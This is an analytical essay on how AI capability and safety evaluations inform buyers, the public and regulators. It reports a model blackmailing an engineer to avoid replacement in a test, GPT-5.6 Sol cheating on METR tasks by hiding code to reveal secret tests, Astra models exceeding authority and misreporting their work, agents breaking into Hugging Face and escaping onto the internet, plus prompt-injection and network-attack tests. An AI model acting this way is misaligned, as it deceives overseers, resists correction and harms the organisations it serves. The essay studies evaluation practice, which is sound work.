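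Permissions can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose a clerk has to approve every reply containing account details, about 25,000 a year, and stops nine out of ten attacks that would otherwise succeed. At a minute each, the approvals cost about $17,000. With this check, X costs $140,000 on the bank's original assumption and $143,000 after the security test, less than Y in both cases. The test no longer changes the bank's choice, and the bank would do better to find out how many attacks get past the clerk.

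In practice, teams often limit their agents' autonomy. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and teams dealt with security mainly by restricting what their agents could do. A test of a model alone can be very useful to a firm that gives its agent wide powers but of little use to a more cautious one.

### When attackers use the same models

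Dangerous capabilities also matter to buyers because criminals can use the same models against them. A bank that only wants an email agent would still be making a serious mistake if it ignored research on AI hacking.

This research affects the bank's security planning more than its choice of model, though. Criminals can use model Y whether or not the bank buys it, so the finding that Y is good at hacking is a strong reason to replace old software sooner and spend more on monitoring, but a poor reason to choose X. AISI's estimate of how fast hacking ability is growing would help the bank's head of security plan that work, but the team choosing an email agent could mostly ignore it.

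Sometimes a model's hacking ability does matter to the purchase. A security team that wants to find flaws in the bank's software should choose the model that is best at finding them. A capable agent is also more dangerous if an attacker takes control of it, or if it exceeds its authority on its own, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July. The bank should give such a model less access to its network. Attackers can use stronger models to write more convincing planted instructions, so the 1% in the bank's test may be too low six months later.

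The argument is much weaker for biology. An epidemic would hurt a bank along with everyone else, but the bank's choice of email agent would not make an epidemic more or less likely.

### What a buyer needs

Like an underwriter, a buyer needs results for the whole system it will use, tested on its own kind of work. The bank in the example needs to know how often its agent sends the wrong person's details after the clerk's check. The model's developer can't measure that, but it can publish how often skilled attackers succeed against the model as customers receive it, and how often the model refuses harmless requests.

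These results hold only for the version of the model that was tested. Pan and colleagues describe a team that had to keep an old model running beside its replacement because the new one would have broken its agents' workflows. Before an upgrade, the bank should run the old and new versions on the same emails and planted instructions and examine every case in which they differ. It should also make enough attempts to detect a change. If an update raised the success rate of attacks from 1% to 3%, 300 attempts would produce about three successes before and nine after, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 attempts, the counts would be about 10 and 30, a difference unlikely to be chance.

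Banks could share the cost of building such attacks while keeping their customers' emails to themselves. They would have to keep the attacks private too, since a developer could train its next model on them. One engineer whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed withholds his test data for this reason. Each firm would still have to make some judgements itself. The 19 practitioners interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), who build products on existing models or assess them, often had to judge hard-to-define qualities, such as whether an answer suits its context. The bank could ask experienced staff to grade a sample of replies without telling them which version wrote each one.

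A bank that buys a finished agent can do this only if it knows when the model inside has changed. Its contract should require the vendor to announce a change in advance and to keep the old version available while the bank repeats its tests.

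## The view that the public is the audience that counts

Most people affected by AI have no contract with a developer, so they can't use one to demand information as a bank can. They can still vote, change jobs, stop using a product or write about what worries them, and companies and governments take notice when enough people do so at once.

The argument for putting the public first is that it limits what everyone else can decide. Regulators enforce laws that legislators pass, and legislators want to be re-elected. Developers need customers and staff. Executives and officials may also have reasons to keep quiet about a danger they know of. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie object that Anthropic alone decided which critical software to protect first, while the people who would suffer from a mistake had no say.

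Publishing also lets outsiders check a developer's claims. If 300 specialists read a claim and each independently has a 1% chance of noticing a given mistake, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. An internal committee of five people who each have a 20% chance, likewise independently, would catch it about 67% of the time.

A finding is worth almost nothing to one member of the public acting alone, because one vote or one cancelled subscription rarely changes anything. It becomes valuable when it leads many people to act in the same way, which depends on the form in which it reaches them.

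### What a system card contains

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 had 120 pages, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). A year later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview had about 245.

The Mythos card first covers the training data and the release decision, then has chapters on biological and chemical weapons, automated research, cyberattacks, alignment, the model's possible welfare, and general benchmarks. Another chapter collects employees' impressions of the model. An appendix covers topics closer to ordinary users' concerns, such as child safety and political bias. Unless Anthropic notes otherwise, the results come from the final version of the model with its safeguards on, though some of the weapons tests used a version without safeguards.

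Outsiders have to take parts of the card on trust. Anthropic's models had started to improve faster, and the company concluded that human researchers were responsible, not AI. It says its interviews with those researchers are its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support publicly, because the details are sensitive.

Hardly anyone reads a 245-page card, so most people learn of its findings only after several rounds of selection. The developer picks a few results for its announcement. Reporters work from the announcement and sometimes the card, editors write a headline, and columnists and social media users pick up the story. The abstract of the Mythos card contains no test scores, but Anthropic published a technical blog post with striking ones on the same day, 7 April 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026) appeared the next evening.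 Thomas Friedman put aside the war with Iran to write about the model in the *New York Times*. Newport calls his column alarming in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*

### The blackmail scenario

The programmer Simon Willison quoted the relevant passage of the Opus 4 card on his blog in 2025. Testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the change was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences for its goals. In this narrow setting, Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair 84% of the time, far more often than earlier versions, as Notebookcheck reported.

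The result shows what the model did in a situation that testers designed to tempt it, not how likely an office assistant is to blackmail somebody. Fortune (2025) mentioned in its opening summary that the test scenario was fictional. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* opened with a model that can blackmail developers and "isn't afraid to use it", and described the fictional company afterwards. That wording makes the model sound bold and leaves out the testers' part in producing the threat.

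Axios also reported that Anthropic had given a model its Level 3 safety rating for the first time. The article explained that the rating was largely about weapons. But a hurried reader could easily have concluded that the reason was blackmail, which made a more interesting story than the biology results behind the rating.

According to another post by Willison, Anthropic later tested 16 models and emphasised that the problem was not unique to its own models. The first headlines appeared before that comparison, so they gave people a reason to distrust Claude but no way to tell whether a competitor's product was any better.

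### Mythos Preview and the 181 exploits

The claims that spread in April 2026 came largely from a blog post by Anthropic's own security researchers, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). It reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. The model had turned flaws in Firefox 147 into working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) 181 times, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* included this comparison.

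The card gives the full conditions of the Firefox test. The test started from crashes that Opus 4.6, not Mythos Preview, had found. Anthropic sorted them into 50 categories and gave Mythos Preview five attempts at each, 250 in all, so 181 successes would be about 72%. The target was the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, with no sandbox to isolate it from the rest of the computer and none of the browser's other defences. Almost every success used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed in the next version.

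So 181 is the number of successful attempts, not the number of flaws, and to harm a real Firefox user an attacker would also have needed a way past the defences missing from the test. Even Schneier, who complains that the public saw only a "highlight reel", wrote that Mythos had turned flaws it found into "181 usable attacks". The comparison with Opus 4.6 is better supported. When Anthropic removed the two flaws and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models. Overall, it used four different flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 used one, unreliably.

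The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws is partly an extrapolation. Contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if this rate held for the rest, there would be over a thousand critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. In its public announcement, Anthropic wrote simply that the model had identified thousands of unknown flaws, "many of them critical".

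Schneier asks how often the model raises a false alarm, and agreement about severity doesn't answer that. The researchers reply that a tool can automatically confirm the type of bug they concentrated on, and that all 112 reports Opus 4.6 had produced for Firefox were genuine. This is good evidence for bugs of that type but not for others. Anthropic couldn't describe most of the flaws because over 99% of them were still unfixed. Instead, it published hashes, which are short codes computed from its private documents, so that readers can later check that it had the evidence in April.

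In outside tests, the model also failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The networks it did defeat had weak security and no active defenders. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* drew on AISI's separate tests to tell readers that the danger was real but "more bounded than the company has implied".

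Other accounts moved further from the evidence. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, wrote that the model had "taught itself to hack". Anthropic claimed that it had not trained the model specifically for this, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. That is surprising, but it doesn't mean the model set out to learn anything.

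Semafor's phrase "too powerful for release" fairly summarized Anthropic's decision, but Anthropic wrote in the card that its safety policy had not required the decision and that it still considered catastrophic risks low. When Fable 5 came out in June, IFLScience described it as an AI that Anthropic had suggested was too risky for the public. People who had seen only the April headlines had reason to feel misled, although Anthropic had also written in the card that it was developing safeguards for a general release.

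### Three figures for one model

METR (2026) published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon at 50% reliability. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one case it hid code in its submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts:

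| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the test's reliable range |

Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones and could not fully automate AI research.

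The press mostly repeated the lowest and highest figures. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) both put the range from 11.3 to over 270 hours near the top. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gave the same two numbers and mentioned the middle estimate only as too uncertain to use. R&D World printed all three estimates. An editor with room for only one should have chosen 11.3 hours, because it follows METR's usual rule and can be compared with the results for earlier models. Transformer used that figure to place GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos.

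All four outlets reported METR's doubts about the numbers, so these caveats reached readers much more reliably than the conditions of the Firefox test did. One reason may be that METR put its figures and its warning in the same paragraph. The cheating also made a better headline than any of the numbers.

OpenAI's own card gives a figure that is more useful to an ordinary user. In about 0.25% of coding tasks that OpenAI drew from its employees' work, the model did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Transformer reported this as one task in 400 and gave examples, such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services.

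### How people read the numbers

People interpret METR's chart of time horizons in so many ways that The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) calls it a "Rorschach test". Optimists use it to argue that human-level AI is near, people worried about safety treat it as a warning of catastrophe, and executives have changed their companies' strategies because of it. The chart measures none of the things they are arguing about. Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, then on METR's technical staff, who thought people were "reading too much into the graph". Thompson argues that a measure loses precision as it becomes a meme.

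These observations come from journalists and testers, so they show that some people misread the chart but not how many. The Amsterdam interviews were more systematic, though small in number, and most newspaper readers probably know less about benchmarks than the city's technical staff did. In an experiment, researchers could show one group only a headline and another group the same headline with the test conditions, then ask both what they expect the model to do and, more importantly, what they would do about it.

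### Panic and publicity

In May 2026, METR's chart of the length of software tasks that AI models can complete put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and alarm spread on social media. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, called the reaction unjustified in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar, and that the chart covers only software tasks, while a software engineer may oversee projects that last months. He also thinks much of the recent progress came from connecting models to conventional tools such as code interpreters, and he compares people who extend the curve indefinitely with someone who expects a baby to keep doubling in weight.

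He is right about what the chart leaves out, but whether a 50% success rate is alarming depends on how much each failure matters. An attacker with a 50% chance on each of five independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure would be lower, because a model that lacks a necessary skill fails every time. Still, an attacker can tolerate far more failures than a company that sends an agent's work straight to its customers.

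Marcus also notes that nobody has results at 95% or 99% success. METR (2026) had explained in January why the 99% level is hard to measure. Testers would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, and hardly any of them could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% time horizon would be measured as zero. Marcus accepts that the chart for 80% success has the same general shape, at a much lower level. People therefore had more reason to worry about the direction of progress than about the number 16.

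Other critics suspect that developers want to alarm the public, since a model that is frighteningly good at hacking must also be good at programming. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that dramatic findings suit both the press and the developers, and that a model that misbehaves 1% of the time makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves half the time. David Sacks accused Anthropic of self-serving fear-mongering, and 404 Media wrote that many critics of the industry would agree, because such warnings make AI companies seem more valuable and powerful. Schneier notes that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's Mythos examples with smaller, cheaper public models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, likewise reported that the real risks might already be "out there".

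80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) replies that Anthropic was losing billions in revenue by withholding the model, which would make it a very expensive advertisement. But Anthropic was selling a guarded model of the same class two months later, which weakens this argument. Mozilla's experience is better evidence. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) reports that early access to Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in Firefox 150. Willison (2026) quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that defenders "finally have a chance to win". The count doesn't show how serious the flaws were, but they were real defects in another organisation's product.

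Anthropic also used the card to report results that made the model look less capable. When the company followed up early claims that the model had independently made major research contributions, it found that the contributions were smaller than claimed or different. A finding can be both true and good for business, so the company's motive is a poor guide to whether the finding is right. Schneier would require aggregate performance figures, independent audits, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

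Dario Amodei argued in August that the public's negative view of AI comes mainly from a long-standing distrust of companies, governments and the tech industry, not from warnings about risk (quoted in Willison 2026). If he is right, people will discount a developer's reassuring results as well as its alarming ones, and they will need testers who don't work for the developer.

### Decisions that followed

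It is hard to find a decision that clearly resulted from public reaction. After the Mythos announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the big American banks to strengthen their cyber defences, according to The Spectator, which describes the American reaction as "bordering on panic". The finding evidently mattered to him, but a private warning could have had the same effect without the public's alarm. Anthropic had given government organisations the model to test before the announcement.

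Press reports had a clearer influence in Europe, where they alerted the Commission to some of the break-ins that it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to explain. But these reports described incidents, which are easier to understand than test results and harder to dismiss as artificial.

Customers and investors have mostly carried on as before, and the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus don't seem to have deterred many buyers of its shares. Anthropic published its comparison of 16 models after the blackmail story drew a lot of attention, though it may have planned the work anyway.

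### What the public needs

Most people will see only a few sentences about a finding, so those sentences need to give the test conditions along with the number, a comparison with earlier models, and a plain statement of what the finding implies. For the Firefox result, Anthropic could have written: "In a test copy of Firefox without its outer defences, Mythos Preview wrote working attack code in 181 of 250 attempts. Opus 4.6 managed it twice in several hundred. Almost every success used two flaws that Mozilla has already fixed, so keep your browser up to date."

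Developers are most likely to omit the advice at the end, because writing it requires them to decide who should act. For the blackmail scenario, they could advise people not to give any company's AI agent unsupervised access to private email. If there is nothing for ordinary users to do about a result, the developer can say so and name the people who should act.

Comparisons with earlier models keep each release from looking like a separate shock. In the June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks such as exploit development but only "modestly above" Mythos Preview. Such comparisons need tests that are still hard enough. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges Anthropic used from Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, on every attempt, so those challenges can't measure further improvement.

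The summary should also identify any decision that the finding changed, which would have distinguished the blackmail test from the Level 3 rating. It should disclose who could have stopped publication, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review the post and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. METR did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

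## The view that assessments rarely change anyone's decision

All the views so far assume that somebody would act differently after a bad result. Some people who follow AI testing closely think this rarely happens, and most of them want stronger controls on AI companies.

### Leicht's four warnings

Leicht wants testing to be central to AI policy, but he thinks it may lose its political support. Many prominent testing organisations share donors with the policy groups that lobby for more testing, so opponents can accuse the lobbyists of favouring their friends. Leicht's example is Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who helped draft SB 1047, a California AI bill, while he was involved in Gray Swan, a company that sells tests. Hendrycks resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks it had arguably driven away a lot of support by then.

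A little distrust can make a finding useless. In the earlier example, an alarm from test B raised the regulator's estimate of danger from 1% to 33.6%, well above the 10% at which it would forbid release. If the regulator suspected a 5% chance that the testers would report an alarm whatever they found, it would expect alarms on about 6% of safe models instead of 1%. An alarm would then raise its estimate to only 8.2%, and it would allow the release.

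Leicht would like testers to become ordinary businesses. Government institutes and civil society groups with no stake in the industry would hire them and decide what they test. This would separate testers from lobbyists if those customers had enough money. Without that money, testers would depend on AI companies for income, a conflict of interest like the one Accenture has at Anthropic.

Leicht also thinks testers neglect a model's propensities, meaning what it is likely to do in ordinary use, because they get more attention for dramatic demonstrations of what it can do when pushed. But the finding that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra's release was about propensities. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model exceeded its authority and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model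 "didn't quite meet the bar".

Leicht calls another difficulty the "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that can be seen as either animal. Suppose a model schemed against its users in a test after the testers gave it a certain instruction. People who already feared scheming see proof that the model can do it, and people who didn't fear it point out that the testers prompted the behavior. Leicht finds both readings too simple, because the first overlooks that a new ability often just follows from general progress, and the second overlooks that real users also give models bad instructions.

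If two people differ only in how likely they thought the danger was, a finding should still shift their views in the same direction. If one becomes more worried and the other's view doesn't change, they disagree about what the test measures, and repeating the test won't settle that. Leicht suggests that testers report how often a model misbehaves without prompting and, for misuse, how much harm its help would probably add.

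Finally, Leicht warns that each release after an alarming result makes the next result easier to ignore. If the results show a serious present danger, testers should be telling companies to stop. He believes they show only where the technology is heading, in which case releasing the models is acceptable, and raising the alarm makes testers lose credibility they will need later.

This choice leaves out an important middle option, which is to release the model with safeguards. In the earlier example, an alarm from test A meant an 8.3% chance of danger, too low to justify a ban but high enough to justify safeguards. A developer who adds safeguards and then releases the model has acted on the alarm, though outsiders may think it had no effect.

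OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 gives some support to both readings. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, states that the model ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts on recent flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened its default limits on risky security requests and admits that this makes the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

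OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles when reporting on its work. It released the model anyway and said it was investigating the cause. Seven weeks earlier it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of how that model reported its work. GPT-6.2 may be much better than 6.1 at this, but unless OpenAI publishes the limit it applied, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved or the standard dropped. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) also points to commercial pressure, since the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut.

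GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the equal scores as a loss of ground, because the new model showed more signs of recognising a test and he expects such scores to become more misleading over time.

### Critics who would rather campaign

Some campaigners who want governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, think that testing does more harm than good. They argue that an assessment can restrain a company only if a rule already forbids dangerous models, and that the money and talent spent on testing should go into winning such rules. They also object that testing lets companies carry on until somebody proves that a particular model is dangerous.

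These critics think testers are too close to the companies, whereas Leicht worries that they are too close to campaigners. Developers decide which outsiders can test a model, when, and what they may publish, so a tester who criticises a company too openly may lose access. Staff also move between developers and testing organisations.

Others in the AI safety movement have concluded that benchmarks don't convince policymakers at all. Politicians often know too little about AI to understand what a score implies, and nobody has agreed in advance what a government should do when a model reaches a given score. A finding that a model can't yet do something dangerous may even make politicians complacent.

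Such reassurance can also be false. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a security test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. When other researchers built better tools around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A minister who relaxed after the first result would have underestimated what the model could do.

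Defenders of testing answer that a legislature can pass a safety law more easily if competent testers already exist to apply it. The EU, California and New York have all passed AI laws, which weakens the complaint that testers have no rules to support, but none of these laws requires a model to pass an assessment before release. American drug law also developed in stages. Congress did not require companies to prove that a drug works until 1962, after a public outcry over thalidomide, when it could build on an existing agency and earlier laws.

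Barnett and Thiergart doubt that tests can show a model is safe, but they think a concrete result gives people who disagree about AI a common point of reference, which can help build support for a specific restriction.

Another reply is that experts themselves need the findings to know what the newest models can do. This is a good reply if the experts have a decision to make, as AISI's researchers do when they choose which model to examine more closely. If an expert only becomes better informed, it's fair to ask whether the assessment was worth the money.

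In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim accepts most complaints about the quality of tests. Scores vary with the prompt and the model version, and developers may train on the questions. But he thinks ignoring the results would be worse, because policymakers would then decide without any evidence. They can learn something even from a bad test if they understand what it measured, and the first piece of evidence is usually the most valuable.

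This is a good answer to people who think the tests are too inaccurate to use, but it doesn't answer sceptics who think people would ignore accurate results too. Manheim concedes the sceptics' main point, that information is formally worthless if it changes nobody's actions. He wants company policies or laws to specify in advance what should happen after a given result.

### A test of influence

People on both sides tend to argue in general terms, but particular decisions can be checked with four questions:

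- Did the decision-maker have a live choice, with at least two options that they might really have taken?
- Did they learn of the finding before they decided?
- Did they cite it as a reason?
- Would they probably have made the same choice without it?

The last question matters most and is the hardest to answer. A citation is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because people often look for findings that support what they already want to do.

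| Decision | Live choice? | Finding came first? | Cited? | Same choice without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Commerce restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not in public | Record too thin |
| California, New York and the EU pass AI laws | Yes | Some findings did | Unclear | Record too thin |
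| Burnham makes AI the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency | Yes | AISI's trends did, but its letter probably didn't | Yes, the letter | Record too thin |

The timing of OpenAI's decision to slow the release of GPT-6 Astra makes it the clearest case of an assessment changing a decision. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, after several days of tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI's own framework required the slowdown.

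Not everything OpenAI did that month followed from the tests, however. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the Astra finding and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons for urgency. The break-in alone would probably have led the company to pause some training, but it is very unlikely to have led it to reserve Astra's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, since Astra had no part in it.

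OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after releasing its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems in a simulation based on the Hugging Face case, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on such tests. The accident of 20 September, when another model got onto the internet, may also have made OpenAI more cautious between the two decisions. This shows that testing can change a decision, but the result concerned alignment, so the case is only indirect evidence about capability assessments.

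The Amazon researchers' report of a bypass probably prompted the government's June order. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time that the government had not published the order, so outsiders couldn't check what it cited.

Some defenders of testing say that evaluators often played a key role in getting the AI laws passed, but they don't name a finding that changed a legislator's vote. The laws rely mainly on compute thresholds, which a legislator could support without having seen any test results.

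Burnham's case is less convincing than it looks as evidence that assessments change decisions. He read from AISI's letter to the parliamentary committee, but he had received it only the day before, according to a transcript that committee member Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In a question during the debate, Byrne treated Burnham's plan to put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency as already known. Two weeks earlier, the committee had published a report containing many of the principles Burnham announced. AISI's earlier work may well have shaped his views, but only his private briefings could show that.

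In both cases where a finding probably changed the choice, a developer was acting on its own results. There may be a third such case. On the day Burnham spoke, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to make it safer, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The article doesn't mention any test result behind the delay.

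These cases are also well known because a decision changed. Models that companies released on schedule after a worrying result attract less attention, so the table probably makes assessments look more influential than they are.

### Three ways to have no value

An assessment can be worthless because nobody reads it. This happens to most of the detail in system cards.

An assessment can also be worthless because its reader has no power to act. In October 2026, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release a system whose risks they couldn't control, but he couldn't make them comply. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI policy, who found no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on developers in the government's plans. California's attorney general also can't block a release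 on the basis of a test score.

Finally, a reader may have the power to act but make the same choice whatever the result. Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Taken literally, this means no finding could persuade him to support another guardrail. His administration has been more flexible, since it restricted two models in June. Other examples are an insurer whose policy excludes AI whatever the tests show, and a bank whose choice of email agent doesn't depend on the results of a study of pathogens.

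On this evidence, the most common problem with findings about dangerous capabilities is that the people who receive them lack the power to act. Developers can act on them and sometimes do, but most officials who receive them can only advise, warn or propose a law. This is more encouraging than the sceptics' account, because a legislature can give a regulator new powers. But the lack of power could also hide the third problem. Nobody knows whether British ministers would block a model after a bad result, because they have never had the power to. The European Commission has had that power since August and has not yet publicly used it in response to a test.

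### Records that would settle the argument

Testing can be useful even if few assessments change a decision. In the earlier example, test B changes the regulator's choice for only 149 of 10,000 models, or 1.5%, but it is still worth 0.35 per model. A regulator who used such a test on 30 models would have a 64% chance of seeing no alarm. To learn whether readers act on assessments, we should therefore look at what happens after alarms. If no decision changed after any of 20 recorded alarms, we could be about 95% confident that readers change their minds after fewer than 14% of alarms.

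Before a test, the decision-maker would record the current plan, the alternatives, and the results that would lead to a different choice. Afterwards the record would need the result, the date the decision-maker saw it, the decision, including any added safeguards, and the reasons for it. It would also have to include cases where nothing changed, because sceptics can't show that companies ignore warnings if companies publish only the ones they acted on.

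Developers could manipulate such a record by writing down a reckless first plan, so that an ordinary release would look like a response to the test. Embedded evaluators could prevent this if they saw the plan when it was written and could compare it with the company's internal schedule.

Governments could keep similar records of advice from their testing bodies. Some records might have to stay secret for years, but even a sealed note from early November would show what Burnham intended to do before he received AISI's letter.

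Leicht proposes that each assessment end with a recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", and say whether it concerns the current model or the direction of progress. The recommendation could come from a neutral body that combines several results, because testers may not want that responsibility. Anyone could then count how often companies overrode a warning and see what happened next. If companies regularly overrode warnings about current models, a lack of harm would suggest that the testers were too alarmist, while serious harm would show that the companies should have listened.

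## Whether one assessment can serve several readers

An assessment that leaves one reader's decision unchanged can still be worth its cost if it changes another's. Good tests are expensive to build, so a developer, a regulator and an insurer could save money by sharing one, but it may suit some of them badly. In the earlier example, the developer would have lost only 0.08 per model by sharing test B, while the regulator would have gained nothing from sharing test A.

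The American government is trying both approaches. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, announced a platform that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In August it published a draft method, the TEVV-Athlon framework, for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". NIST (2026) asked for comments from people who run tests and from people who read evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists.

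### How the decision shapes the test

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends that before evaluators design a test, they identify the decision, work out the threat, choose the critical capability and set a threshold.

In the paper's running example, a decision-maker is deciding whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. Experts will interpret the results. The decision-maker cares only about the next year and its own territory, so if that territory has no nuclear plants, the evaluators can ignore attacks on them.

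The threat in this case comes from insiders, developers who already work at the sites they might attack. They can program and know the systems, so a model that helps with either adds little. They need more help with lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others on the same network, so the evaluators treat it as the critical capability. A model crosses their threshold if, in 10% of attempts, it writes code that moves through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server. The evaluators can run this code against the security products that the infrastructure uses. They should agree on the threshold before the test, because people who dislike the result will otherwise argue about where it should have been.

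Now suppose an insurer is pricing cyber cover for small companies. The likely attackers are criminals who know nothing about their targets, so finding a way in becomes a critical capability, although the evaluators could leave it out when the threat was insiders. The insurer also needs the success rate itself rather than a threshold. If attacks succeed 2% of the time instead of 1%, its claims roughly double, even though both rates are far below 10%.

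An export-control official would measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what a foreign intelligence service could already do with its own experts and tools. A company buying the finished product has more use for an estimate of the risk that remains when the safeguards are working.

Even the scoring depends on the reader's decision. A reader worried about a model attacking on its own needs to know how often it completes the whole task, while one worried about a model helping a human attacker also needs to know which parts it can do, because the human may be able to do the rest.

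The paper's advice favours custom tests, and three of the people who wrote it have an interest in selling them. They work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells evaluations to AI developers and governments, as Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) disclose in *AI Security Priorities*. Still, the insurer's case shows that the reasoning holds regardless of who profits from it.

### AISI's simulated network attack

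AISI built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control of it. The network has about twenty computers in four sections, according to Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve*. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI expected the model to do better with more.

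In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

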